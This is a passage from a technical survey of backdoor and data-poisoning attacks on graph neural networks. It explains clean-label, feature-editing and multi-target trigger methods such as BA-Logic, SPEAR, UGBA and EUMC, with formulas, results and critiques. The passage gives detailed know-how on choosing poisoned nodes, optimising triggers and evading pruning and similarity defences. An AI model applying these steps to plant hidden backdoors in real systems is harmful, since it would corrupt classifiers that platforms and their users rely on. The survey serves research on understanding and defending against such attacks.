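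Against ChebNet, another kind of GNN, the attack with a 4% poisoning rate had an average ASR of 88% on Cora, 99% on Citeseer, 89% on Pubmed and 98% on Flickr, taken over all categories, attacked one at a time. Xing and colleagues also ran the attack with false labels on randomly chosen nodes, which directly measures how much ASR the attacker loses by keeping labels true. The table shows averages over the categories for GraphSAGE.

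| Graph | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| Citeseer | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Pubmed | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| Flickr | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The average for Cora hides one very large gap. For category 2, the ASR was 47.6% with true labels and 98.5% with false ones.

The trigger is real evidence for the target category, so it might also work on an unpoisoned model. When Xing and colleagues put the same values in random positions, the average on Cora fell from 80% to 40%. The meaning of the chosen features evidently matters, as it would in an evasion attack.

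Pruning edges can make a feature trigger stronger. In the averaging example, a host with $d$ neighbours and a second feature of $s$ has a second average of $s/(1+d)$, which rises as the host loses neighbours. On Cora, strict pruning raised the attack success rate for category 2 from 65% to 95% and lowered clean accuracy by more than 16 points.

Xia and colleagues choose their poisoned nodes more carefully. Their CGBA trains a surrogate GCN on clean data and scores each node of the target category by

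$$\text{Score}(v) = -\left(p_{v,y_t} + \beta \deg(v)\right)$$

where $p_{v,y_t}$ is the surrogate's confidence in the target category and $\beta$ is 0.01. The nodes with the highest scores are those that the surrogate doubts and that have few neighbours to disturb. GraphLIME, a method for explaining a GNN's predictions, then finds the features that matter most for these nodes.

The attack optimises one fixed set of values for 5% of the features. One loss term raises the surrogate's confidence that the poisoned nodes belong to the target category, and two others keep those nodes similar to their neighbours and to their original features. For binary features, the attack rounds the optimised values to 0 or 1.

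The ASR was between 94% and 100% against four architectures with 2% of training nodes poisoned on Cora and Citeseer and 1% on Pubmed. Pruning lowered the average ASR by less than two points. The poisoning budgets were fairly large in absolute terms, at about 38 nodes on Cora and 138 on Pubmed, because 70% of each graph was labelled for training, compared with 10% in most of the work described earlier. However, half as many poisoned nodes were enough for an ASR of 97% on Pubmed. The surrogate was trained only on clean data, so a trigger that changes its predictions may also change those of an unpoisoned victim model, and poisoning may account for only part of the ASR.

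### Making the model depend on the trigger

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied why existing attacks that attach trigger nodes fail when poisoned nodes keep their true labels. They restricted GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to labelled nodes of the target category and added an attack that uses random graphs as triggers. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, ASR was 22% for random graphs, 38% for GTA, 64% for DPGBA and 71% for UGBA. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each ASR by at most one percentage point, so a shortage of poisoned nodes did not cause the failures.

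Their explanation is that the triggers have little influence on the trained model's predictions. They used GNNExplainer to rank the nodes that influenced each poisoned node's prediction, and measured how often trigger nodes were among the top three. On Cora, this rate was 12% for random graphs, 21% for GTA, 34% for DPGBA and 42% for UGBA. The ASRs against a GCN followed the same order, at 18%, 32%, 60% and 68%. Clean neighbours usually mattered more than the trigger, as expected from the argument about true labels.

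Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem. For a host $v_i$ with $d_i$ neighbours, it limits the probability that the trigger succeeds:

$$P\left(f(\tilde v_i) = y_t\right) \le 2F \exp\left(-\frac{d_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2}{2FS^2}\right)$$

$F$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest absolute value a feature can take, $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of category $y$, and $\gamma$ is the trigger's importance. The limit rises as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

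The theorem is much weaker evidence than the measurements. Pubmed has 500 features, so if they lie between 0 and $S$, the squared distance between two category averages is at most $500S^2$. Even at that distance and with $\gamma = 0$, the theorem's limit stays above 1, and so rules out nothing, unless the host has at least 14 neighbours. The average Pubmed node has between four and five. The proof also replaces $\gamma$ with the share of the host's neighbours that are trigger nodes, and assumes that those nodes resemble the target category. It therefore shows that having more neighbours that resemble the target category makes the attack easier, but doesn't explain why some triggers matter more than others of the same size.

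BA-Logic, the attack that follows from this diagnosis, first selects labelled nodes of the target category with the highest values of

$$U(v) = \left(1 - p_{v,y_t}\right) - \sum_c p_{v,c} \log p_{v,c}$$

The first term is high when a GCN trained on clean data gives the target category a low probability, and the second is high when the GCN spreads probability evenly across all categories. If the first of three categories is the target, a node with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.69, and one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.49.

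An MLP then generates a three-node trigger from the host's features, as in UGBA. The new part is a loss that makes the surrogate rely on the trigger. The importance of node $u$ for the prediction on host $v_i$ is the length of the gradient of the target category's score with respect to $u$'s features, written $I_i(u)$. This is quick to compute, whereas GNNExplainer would have to run a separate optimisation for every node. The loss is

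$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{v_i \in V} \max\left(0,\; T - \left(\sum_{u \in g_i} I_i(u) - \sum_{u \in N_i} I_i(u)\right)\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the trigger and $N_i$ the clean nodes that influence the host. The trigger's total importance must exceed that of the clean nodes by a margin $T$. Beyond that margin the loss is zero, because maximising importance without limit would produce enormous gradients and damage the model. With $T = 32$, a trigger scoring 50 against 30 for the clean nodes incurs a loss of 12.

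A gradient measures how strongly a prediction would respond to a change in a node's features, which differs from how much those features contribute now. In the linear averaging model, every node has the same gradient whatever its features are, so a generator could not reduce this loss if the weights were fixed. In a real GNN, the trigger's features affect which hidden units are active, so the generator has some control over the loss.

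The complete attack's loss is the sum of $\mathcal{L}_A$, the ordinary attack loss, and a term that keeps connected nodes similar. The surrogate trains on the poisoned graph with all labels correct, and its updates alternate with the generator's as before. The table shows results against a GCN when all attacks use true labels.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | GTA | DPGBA | UGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
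| Cora | 100 | 32.5% | 59.6% | 68.3% | 98.5% |
| Pubmed | 100 | 38.8% | 64.2% | 71.2% | 96.8% |
| Flickr | 200 | 48.1% | 69.7% | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 200 | 37.2% | 59.0% | 69.7% | 98.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on each graph. BA-Logic also reached 87% on a graph of 2.4 million products. Training took 156 seconds on OGB-arxiv, a little more than twice as long as DPGBA.

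The importance loss seems to account for most of BA-Logic's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues used BA-Logic's choice of nodes in the other attacks, UGBA's average on Cora rose only from 68% to 69%. A 2024 attack by Fan and Dai that uses one trigger node gained the most, rising from 35% to 57%.

Attacks that keep the true labels still need more poisoned nodes. On Cora, BA-Logic's ASR was 65% with 10 poisoned nodes, 87% with 20 and 96% with 50. UGBA, which uses false labels, averaged 97% with 10 in tests by Dai and colleagues. The protocols differ, but needing five times as many poisoned nodes for about the same ASR is probably the right order of magnitude.

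### Triggers without new nodes or edges

Other researchers kept the false labels and tried to make the structural change smaller. In 2022, *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* reduced the trigger to a single node. The attacker links this node to the target node, which still adds an edge that a defender could find.

*SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes that edge by writing the trigger into the features of existing nodes. It changes at most 2% of the features or five features, whichever is greater, so the limit is 28 on Cora, 10 on Pubmed and 5 on OGB-arxiv. Unlike the two attacks called CGBA, SPEAR gives its poisoned nodes false labels.

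SPEAR uses a GNN trained on clean data to predict the categories of the unlabelled nodes. It then poisons an equal number of nodes from each predicted category, choosing those with the least certain predictions. The reasoning, as in clean-label attacks, is that strong evidence for a node's true category competes with the trigger.

The attack then chooses which features to edit, and uses the same ones for every node so that the model sees a consistent pattern. Let $r(A)$ measure how well the clean model predicts the labels when it sees only the features in the set $A$. The importance of feature $m$ is its Shapley value, an average of the improvement that $m$ brings to every possible set of other features:

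$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{A \subseteq D \setminus \{m\}} \binom{F-1}{|A|}^{-1} \left(r(A \cup \{m\}) - r(A)\right)$$

$D$ is the set of all $F$ features. Suppose there are only two features, $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is 0 with neither, 3 with $a$ alone, 1 with $b$ alone and 5 with both. Then $a$ improves the prediction by 3 on its own and by 4 when added to $b$, so its importance is the average of the two, 3.5. The importance of $b$ is 1.5. On OGB-arxiv, the sum for each feature has $2^{127}$ terms, so any practical version has to estimate the sum from samples. The attacker can also exclude sensitive features, such as credit records, when choosing features.

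The last component is an adaptive trigger generator. Unlike UGBA's generator, it also receives information from the host's neighbours, which it combines with the surrogate's layers. It outputs numbers to add to the chosen features. Replacing this neighbourhood information with an MLP lowered the ASR by 22 points on Cora, 4 on Pubmed and 1 on OGB-arxiv.

With fewer than 1% of training nodes poisoned and no defence, SPEAR's ASR was 98.9% on Cora, 95.0% on Pubmed and 97.0% on OGB-arxiv, with no loss of clean accuracy. ASR stayed above 89% when Ding and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the nodes in the training graph, which is about eight on Pubmed. The attack remained effective on OGB-arxiv when it could edit just one feature. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes another node-level attack that selects and modifies features.

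A limit on the number of edited features does not limit the size of the edits. SPEAR is supposed to control size with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{v_i \in V_P} -\log\left(1 + \alpha\left(1 - \cos(x_i, \tau_i)\right)\right)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the edited version of the features $x_i$. As printed, this has the wrong sign. With $\alpha = 1$, an unchanged node contributes 0 and a node at right angles to its original features contributes $-0.69$, so minimising the loss rewards large changes. The mistake may be only in the paper.

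Pan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between SPEAR's poisoned nodes and the average of their neighbours. On OGB-arxiv it was 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes. An edit roughly at right angles to both the node's original features and its neighbours' average would have to be about nine times as long as the original feature vector to lower the similarity this much. On Flickr the difference was negligible (0.31 against 0.32). SPEAR, which adds no trigger edges for Prune to cut, kept an ASR above 95% against that defence, but a defence that looks for nodes unlike their neighbours reduced the ASR to 7% or less.

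### Fake nodes or edited ones

The attacks make different demands on the attacker during training.

| Attack | Labels | Nodes and edges | Features of existing nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, DPGBA | Adds false ones | Adds trigger nodes and edges | Unchanged |
| PerCBA | Unchanged | Cuts edges of poisoned nodes | Edited |
| Xing and colleagues | Unchanged | Unchanged | Edited |
| CGBA (Xia and colleagues) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Edited |
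| SPEAR | Adds false ones | Unchanged | Edited |
| BA-Logic | Unchanged | Adds trigger nodes and edges | Unchanged |

Zhang and colleagues argue that editing existing nodes is harder than adding fake ones, because a platform protects its users' profiles. Ding and colleagues prefer to edit nodes because new edges are conspicuous, although they accept that trying to change someone's credit record would probably set off an alarm.

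Which is more plausible depends mostly on who owns the node. People can easily edit their own profiles, and an attacker who wants to pass as an honest user may well own the account under attack. Changing the text of other people's published papers is much harder than publishing a new paper that cites them. So Zhang and colleagues are probably right about nodes that belong to others.

An attacker could run genuine accounts, put the trigger in their profiles, and wait for the platform to label them honest. The attacker would not need false labels or access to anyone else's account. But CGBA picks its poisoned nodes from the whole target category, and SPEAR picks them from all unlabelled nodes. An attacker limited to their own accounts could not choose the most uncertain nodes in the graph, and would probably need more poisoned nodes.

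### The supply of correctly labelled nodes

Keeping labels true is harder when an attack has several target categories. An attacker who can falsify labels can poison any node for any category, but a clean-label attacker who relies on labelled nodes, as in every such attack above except PerCBA, must find enough of them in each target category, so the smallest category could limit the whole attack. This is an inference, since the experiments described here attack only one category at a time.

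The limit would probably matter if an attack targeted every category. The protocol of Dai and colleagues labels 10% of Cora, which gives about 270 labels, or 39 per category on average. BA-Logic needed 50 poisoned nodes to reach 96% for one category. At that rate, seven categories would take 350 nodes, which is more than the number of labels. On OGB-arxiv, 200 nodes for each of 40 categories would take 8,000 of about 16,900 labels.

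Poisoning most of a category's training nodes could also lower clean accuracy in that category, because the model may learn that nodes without a trigger belong to other categories. A false-label attack avoids this because the nodes that truly belong to the target category have no trigger.

Results on Flickr provide some indirect evidence. Xing and colleagues used 44,625 training nodes, and category sizes ranged from 1,742 to 18,814 nodes. A poisoning rate of 1% was enough for the two largest categories, while attacks on the others were weak below 2%. If the rate refers to all training nodes, the 4% used in the main experiment is 1,785 nodes, more than the smallest category contains. Large categories may also be easier targets because a model that is wrong half the time tends to predict common categories.

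Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a shrinking target category more directly by hiding some of its labels. BA-Logic's success declined more than when they hid labels at random from all categories. The target was always category 0, so the test doesn't show how several target categories would affect one another.

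## From one target category to several: first attempts and why generators struggled

Every attack described so far has a single target category, which the attacker fixes before training. To target a different category, the attacker would have to poison the graph again and wait for the owner to retrain the model. A multi-category attack plants several triggers at once, and the model's prediction for a node depends on which trigger the attacker attaches to it. The model could classify the same paper in a citation graph as robotics with one trigger and as genetics with another.

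### The objective

Suppose there are $K$ target categories, and let $\tilde{v}_i^{(k)}$ stand for node $v_i$ with a trigger for category $k$ attached. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Attack by Yourself*, define the attack with a sum over both nodes and categories:

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{v_i \in V_U} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\left(f_{\theta^*(\omega)}(\tilde{v}_i^{(k)}),\, k\right)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{v_i \in V_P^{(k)}} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i^{(k)}),\, k\right)$$

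Here $\omega$ stands for all the triggers or trigger generators, $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, and $V_P^{(k)}$ contains the poisoned nodes with the false label $k$. The formula above divides the poisoned nodes among the categories, because a training node can have only one label and the algorithm of Li and colleagues gives each poisoned node one randomly chosen category. Their printed formula instead pairs every poisoned node with every category.

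The first line has $K$ terms for each node because every trigger should work on every node. Li and colleagues compute only one of these terms per node, for a randomly drawn category, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of targets. On average, this term equals the full sum divided by $K$.

Each target needs its own shift of the host's representation, and the earlier linear model, with a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ for each category $c$, shows how the shifts must differ. Let $S_c$ be the host's score for category $c$ before the attack, and let the triggers for categories $a$ and $b$ shift the host's representation by $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$. Trigger $a$ must put category $a$ ahead of $b$, and trigger $b$ must do the reverse:

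$$S_a + \langle \mathbf{w}_a, \Delta_a\rangle > S_b + \langle \mathbf{w}_b, \Delta_a\rangle, \qquad S_b + \langle \mathbf{w}_b, \Delta_b\rangle > S_a + \langle \mathbf{w}_a, \Delta_b\rangle$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the host's own scores and leaves

$$\langle \mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b,\; \Delta_a - \Delta_b\rangle > 0$$

The two shifts must therefore differ in a direction that the model's weights separate. The more alike the triggers are, the larger the difference in weights has to be.

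### What a useless set of triggers scores

With $N$ attacked nodes and $K$ target categories, the average ASR is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{KN} \sum_{v} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tilde{v}^{(k)}) = k\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the prediction matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prediction for each node is the same whichever trigger the attacker attaches. It can then match at most one of the $K$ targets, so the ASR is at most $1/K$. If every category is a target, the prediction always matches exactly one of them, and the ASR is exactly $1/K$. That is 33.3% with three categories, 14.3% with seven and 2.5% with forty, even if the triggers have no effect at all.

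Multiplying the ASR by $K$ gives the average number of triggers that work on each node. When every category is a target, a useless set of triggers scores 1 and a perfect set scores $K$.

Li and colleagues attacked every category on six graphs, with and without defences, and SBA, the random fixed trigger, always scored exactly the baseline of $1/K$. The standard deviation was 0.0 in the results for individual architectures. If SBA had used a different trigger for each target, small differences between runs would probably have changed at least one score by a tenth of a point, so the trigger in these tests probably didn't depend on the target category. In that case the score had to be $1/K$, and it doesn't measure how well $K$ different fixed triggers would work.

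### The first attacks with several targets

In 2022, *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* showed that a single added node could make a GCN assign other nodes to any category. The attacker can read the trained GCN's weights but can't change them, and doesn't poison the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker drops the GCN's nonlinear functions, which reduces its layers to one weight vector per category. The attacker scores each feature by subtracting its weight for each other category from its weight for the target category and adding up the differences. The attacker then sets the trigger node's highest-scoring features to 1 and the rest to 0. This calculation doesn't depend on which node the trigger is attached to, so the attacker needs only one trigger node per category for the whole graph.

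A version that chooses features by their gradients did slightly better. On Cora, with 50 features set to 1, its success rate ranged from 68% for the hardest category to 97% for the easiest. With 200 features, it reached at least 96% for every category. An ordinary GCN evidently responds to a different trigger for each category without any poisoning, at least if the attacker can read the weights and use enough features. The triggers also can't interfere with one another during training, because the model never trains on them.

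In the conference poster *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Xu and Picek (2023) used poisoning instead. In their One-to-N attack, different values of the same trigger select different target categories. In their N-to-One attack, the backdoor activates only when all $N$ triggers are present. This makes accidental activation less likely, but the attack still has only one target. Initial experiments on node classification gave success rates of up to 99.72%, but this maximum doesn't show how performance changes as the number of targets grows.

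The survey by Yang and colleagues also reports that the One-to-N attack uses the values of several features. This probably matters on a graph because averaging over neighbours changes the values. Suppose a model computes the average $a$ of one feature over a host and its neighbours, and gives three categories the scores $0$, $2a-1$ and $4a-4$. On a host with no neighbours, a value of 1 selects the second category and a value of 2 selects the third. But if the host has one neighbour whose feature is zero, a value of 2 averages to 1 and selects the second category. If the attacker uses a separate feature for each target, averaging weakens the signal for one target without turning it into the signal for another.

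*Multi-target label backdoor attacks on graph neural networks* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a learned generator. According to the survey, the attack first uses explainability techniques to choose which nodes to poison and where to put the triggers. It then represents each target category by a one-hot code, which has a 1 in that category's position and zeros elsewhere, so the second of three targets is $(0, 1, 0)$. Finally, it trains the trigger generator and the GNN together with two-level optimisation, as in GTA.

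If the generator receives the code together with the host's features, the code adds a different learned offset to the first layer for each category, and all categories share the remaining weights. The alternative is to train a separate generator for each category, as Li and colleagues did when they extended UGBA.

The survey lists Wang and colleagues' attacker as controlling the model and its training loss, which would be a much stronger assumption than data poisoning. But it lists UGBA the same way, and UGBA controls only its own surrogate model, so the entry may not mean that the attacker can access the victim's model.

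### Several triggers for whole graphs

In graph classification, *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026; first circulated in January 2026 as *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*) planted up to ten triggers in one model. For each target, the attacker generates a separate random subgraph, gives its nodes random features if the dataset has features, and joins it to the host graph by one edge. The attacker then adds this trigger to 5% of the training graphs in every other category and relabels them as the target, using different graphs for each target.

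On CIFAR-10, an image dataset represented as graphs, the average ASR was 99.9% with either three or ten targets. The loss of clean accuracy grew from 0.8 points with three targets to 3.1 with ten.

Khan and colleagues also tried the older method, in which the trigger replaces part of the host graph. With three targets on MNIST, the success rates were 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1%. These add up to about 100%, so on average only one trigger worked on each graph, which matches the baseline for triggers the model can't tell apart. Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 18.1%. The attack poisoned only about 13.5% of the training graphs, so a drop this large suggests that training broke down. But on CIFAR-10, replacement succeeded more than 99% of the time for all three targets.

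Separate random triggers work on whole graphs but may not work on single nodes. A whole-graph model pools the representations of all nodes, so every trigger node contributes directly to the result. Joining the trigger to the host by five edges instead of one made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. In node classification, a trigger can affect its host only through the edges that connect them, and it competes with the host's real neighbours.

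The poisoning budgets also differ greatly. With ten equally common categories, poisoning 5% of the graphs in the other nine for each target uses 4.5% of the training graphs per target, or 45% for all ten. The attack with three targets needed much less, since poisoning 1% of the graphs in each eligible category still gave success rates above 99.7%. Li and colleagues poisoned 300 nodes on Flickr for all seven targets together, about 0.3% of the graph.

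Trigger size probably matters less. The default triggers on CIFAR-10 had about 24 nodes, but triggers of two or three nodes succeeded at least 99% of the time. With so few nodes, the triggers must differ mainly in their features. Khan and colleagues could draw these at random from the full range of values, whereas a node-level attack needs features similar to the host's to survive Prune.

### From one target to seven on Flickr

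Li and colleagues measured how well UGBA works with more targets by giving each target category its own generator. The table shows the results on Flickr, which has seven categories. The last two columns are calculated from the number of targets and the ASR without a defence.

| Targets | ASR, no defence | ASR, Prune | ASR, Prune+LD | Working triggers per node | Highest ASR if all triggers give the same prediction |
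|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 1.96 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 1.97 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 1.97 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 34.6% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 1.73 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 29.9% | 26.7% | 30.1% | 1.79 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 24.7% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 1.73 | 14.3% |

The attack works almost perfectly with two targets. With more targets, the ASR falls nearly in inverse proportion to their number, so the number of working triggers per node stays between about 1.7 and 2. It looks as if only about two categories work, however many the attacker adds.

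This is an inference, because an average doesn't show which triggers worked. With seven targets, two triggers might work on nearly every node while the other five fail, or each of the seven might work on about a quarter of the nodes. The results for three and four targets favour the first explanation, since they are within about a point of the 66.7% and 50% expected if two triggers always worked and the rest always failed. Success rates for each category would show which explanation is right.

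Pruning hardly changes the results, so the extra triggers already fail without a defence. The problem is also partly specific to Flickr. On Cora, which has seven categories too, UGBA's ASR with seven targets was 83.1%, or 5.8 working triggers per node. But average clean accuracy fell to 73.4%, compared with 82.5% for an unpoisoned model. On a GCN it fell to 63.3%.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also found that generators can handle several targets. In tests of their defence, multi-target versions of UGBA and DPGBA reached success rates of 96.0% and 90.4% without the defence. Clean accuracy was 81.8%, which suggests that the graph was Cora. They don't give the number of targets in their account of the experiment, which limits its value as evidence, since UGBA does equally well with two targets on Flickr.

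### Possible causes

Li and colleagues blame the generators, which they describe as simple networks with few parameters and no information about the categories. They repeat this explanation in the 2025 conference version. Their own attack, EUMC, takes its triggers from the graph it attacks, and comparing it with the generators helps test whether these are the causes.

The size of the generators seems unlikely to fully explain why they struggled. Each category has its own generator, so the total number of parameters grows with the number of targets. Each generator also has much the same task as the single generator that reached 99.7%, except that its triggers must also differ from those of the other generators. The same design worked for most categories on Cora.

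A more plausible explanation is that the generator lacks category knowledge. UGBA's generator receives the host's features but no information about which features are typical of each category. It can learn this only from the surrogate's response. If the triggers for all categories look alike early in training, the surrogate cannot match each trigger to its false label. The best it can do is give each of the $K$ labels equal probability, for a loss of $\ln K$, or 1.95 with seven targets.

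The surrogate can learn to separate the triggers only once they differ, but it must respond to those differences before the generators can learn which ones are useful. Chance differences would eventually start this process, but they might favour the first one or two categories the surrogate learns to recognise. That would fit the Flickr results, although nobody appears to have tested it. The attack that reads a GCN's weights avoids this problem because the weights directly show which features favour each category.

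Dividing the poisoning budget could also weaken the attack. With 300 poisoned nodes on Flickr, each of seven categories gets about 43. Dai and colleagues reached an ASR of 97% with 80 poisoned nodes and one target, and their training data had about half as many correct labels to counteract the false ones. But on OGB-arxiv, Li and colleagues divided 800 poisoned nodes among 40 categories, 20 each, and UGBA still reached 63.7%. This means about 25 of the 40 triggers worked on an average node, so a shortage of poisoned nodes probably isn't the main reason for the result on Flickr.

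Li and colleagues also point to Flickr's unequal category sizes. In the training set that Xing and colleagues used, the largest category had almost 11 times as many nodes as the smallest. With no other information about a node, a model would give the largest category about 11 times the probability of the smallest, a difference of about 2.4 in their scores. A trigger for the smallest category has to overcome this difference to succeed.

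Flickr's features probably do little to reduce this advantage, since even a clean model has low accuracy there. This could explain why UGBA does so much worse on Flickr than on Cora. Repeating the measurement on a version of Flickr with equal category sizes would test the idea.

### How different can similar triggers be?

UGBA's similarity constraint may also make several targets harder to separate. The argument here is geometric reasoning, not an experimental result. Each trigger node joined to the host must have a cosine similarity of at least $T$ with it, so the angle between them is at most $\arccos T$. Two triggers on opposite sides of the host can be at most twice this angle apart, and their similarity to each other is therefore at least

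$$\cos(2\arccos T) = 2T^2 - 1$$

With $T = 0.8$, each trigger is within 37 degrees of the host, so the two triggers are within 74 degrees of each other. Their similarity is at least 0.28, so they can't be at right angles or point in opposite directions.

More targets tighten the limit. Scale each of the $K$ trigger vectors to length 1 and add them up. Each contributes at least $T$ in the host's direction, so the sum has a length of at least $KT$. Its squared length is also $K$ plus the cosines of all ordered pairs of triggers, of which there are $K(K-1)$. The average similarity between two triggers is therefore at least

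$$\frac{KT^2 - 1}{K - 1}$$

For $T = 0.8$, this gives 0.28 with two targets, 0.58 with seven and 0.63 with forty.

The effect on the attack seems modest. Two unit vectors are 1.41 apart at right angles and 0.92 apart at a cosine similarity of 0.58. By the condition for separating two targets, the model's weights would have to differ about 1.5 times as much to keep the same margin. An attacker could also lengthen the trigger vectors, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

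The limit is also too weak to explain the results on Flickr. Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 on that graph, which lets the average similarity among seven triggers fall as low as 0.13. Li and colleagues used thresholds of 0.6 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv for their own attack. If they used the same thresholds for UGBA, the constraint was tighter on OGB-arxiv, where UGBA did much better despite having forty targets.

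The angles between triggers would matter more if the owner pruned strictly. To survive a pruning threshold of 0.95, seven triggers would need an average similarity with one another of at least 0.89, and the weights would have to differ about three times as much as they would for triggers at right angles.

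## A pool of category-specific subgraphs as triggers, 2024 and 2025

UGBA's generators must learn during training which features point to each category. EUMC (Effective and Unnoticeable Multi-Category attack) provides this information from the start. Li and colleagues cut small subgraphs out of the graph under attack, measure which category each one pushes a clean model towards, and use each subgraph as a starting trigger for that category. Their preprint appeared in December 2024, and they presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025 with Kun Zhu as an additional author. The conference abstract describes the same method but gives no figures. All figures below are from the preprint, and the conference paper may have revised some of them.

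### Building the pool

The attacker first trains a two-layer GCN on the clean training graph and uses this model only to measure candidate triggers. The attacker then uses UGBA's clustering method to choose which nodes to poison. UGBA clusters the nodes of every category except the target, but here every category is a target, and the preprint doesn't say how the selection changes.

To collect candidates, the attacker picks random unlabelled nodes and runs a breadth-first search from each. The search takes the node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, until the subgraph reaches a set size, which is five nodes by default. The preprint describes sampling hundreds of subgraphs.

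The attacker attaches each candidate $t$ to all the poisoned nodes and records how the GCN's predictions change on average. Li and colleagues call the result the attachment probability shift (APS):

$$\text{APS}_t = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v_i \in V_P}\left(f_c(\tilde{v}_i^{\,t}) - f_c(v_i)\right)$$

Here $f_c(v_i)$ is the list of category probabilities that the clean GCN predicts for node $v_i$, and $\tilde{v}_i^{\,t}$ is the same node with candidate $t$ attached. The probabilities sum to 1 with or without the candidate, so the entries of the APS sum to zero.

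Suppose there are three categories, and the average prediction for the poisoned nodes is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Attaching a candidate subgraph changes it to $(0.2, 0.35, 0.45)$, a shift of $(-0.4, 0.05, 0.35)$. The largest entry of the shift is the third, and it exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the attacker assigns the candidate to category 3. If a candidate instead moves the average to $(0.52, 0.36, 0.12)$, the largest entry of the shift is only 0.06, and the attacker discards the candidate. From the candidates that pass the threshold, the attacker keeps the 40 with the largest shifts in each category.

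An average shift of 0.35 could mean that the candidate adds 0.35 at every node, or that it adds 0.7 at half of them and nothing at the rest. The threshold is harder to pass for categories to which the GCN already gives a high probability. If that probability averages 0.85, no candidate can raise the average by more than 0.15.

Random sampling finds few nodes from rare categories, so it may not supply enough triggers for them. In the Flickr training set that Xing and colleagues used, the smallest category had 3.9% of the nodes. About 20 of 500 random starting nodes would belong to it, half the 40 needed for its part of the pool. On OGB-arxiv, a full pool for 40 categories would hold 1,600 triggers, so hundreds of candidates can't fill it. The preprint doesn't explain what the attack does when a category has too few candidates.

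### Choosing and attaching a trigger

To make the model assign a host to category $k$, the attacker scores every trigger in that category's part of the pool and picks the one with the highest score. A trigger's score is the sum of the cosine similarities between its nodes and the host. For example, a trigger whose five nodes each have a similarity of 0.6 scores 3.0. The attacker would pick it over a trigger with similarities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which scores only 2.4 even though it contains the node most like the host.

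The attacker then links the host to the most similar trigger node and to every other trigger node whose similarity exceeds an attachment threshold $\tau_a$. For example, if $\tau_a = 0.2$ and the trigger nodes have similarities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the attacker adds three edges between the trigger and the host. Li and colleagues call this rule "select then attach".

Extra edges increase the trigger's influence. In the earlier averaging example, $m$ linked trigger nodes make up a share $m/(1+d+m)$ of the average for a host with $d$ neighbours. With twenty neighbours, this share is 4.5% for one linked node, 12.5% for three and 19% for five. But the additional nodes resemble the host less, so their edges are easier for a defender to detect.

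EUMC therefore falls between a fixed trigger and an adaptive generator, because it chooses a trigger for each host from at most 40 ready-made ones.

### Optimising the pool

At this stage the triggers are still exact copies of real subgraphs. EUMC now treats the pool as a set of adjustable numbers $\theta_P$ and tunes them against a surrogate GCN. Updates of the surrogate and the pool alternate, as in UGBA. The pool's loss is

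$$\mathcal{L}_a + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h, \qquad \mathcal{L}_h = \sum_{v_i \in V_P}\;\sum_{(v_i, v_j)\in E_i} \max\left(0,\; \tau_L - \cos(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the attack loss and $\alpha$ is 5. The second term is the hinge loss familiar from UGBA, with a similarity threshold $\tau_L$, but it covers less. $E_i$ contains only the edges between the trigger and its host, not those inside the trigger, and the sum runs only over the poisoned nodes instead of the whole training graph. For a new host, similarity depends on whether the pool happens to contain a suitable trigger.

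EUMC computes the attack loss with the shortcut mentioned earlier, using one randomly drawn category per node instead of all $K$. If a node's losses for three categories are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, the full sum is 3.0 and takes three evaluations. One random draw takes one evaluation and averages 1.0, a third of the sum. Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't change which triggers minimise it, so the pool's updates still point in the right direction on average, with some added noise.

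The reduction in computation is large on OGB-arxiv, where the training graph has more than 100,000 unlabelled nodes. With 40 targets, the full loss would need over four million evaluations for each update of the pool. The random version needs one evaluation per node, however many targets there are, and each category still gets about 2,500 hosts per update.

Other parts of the attack do take more work as the number of target categories grows, because the attacker needs a larger pool and more candidates to fill it, and has to test every candidate on every poisoned node. With 500 candidates and 800 poisoned nodes, that is 400,000 combinations, though each takes only a forward pass through a small GCN.

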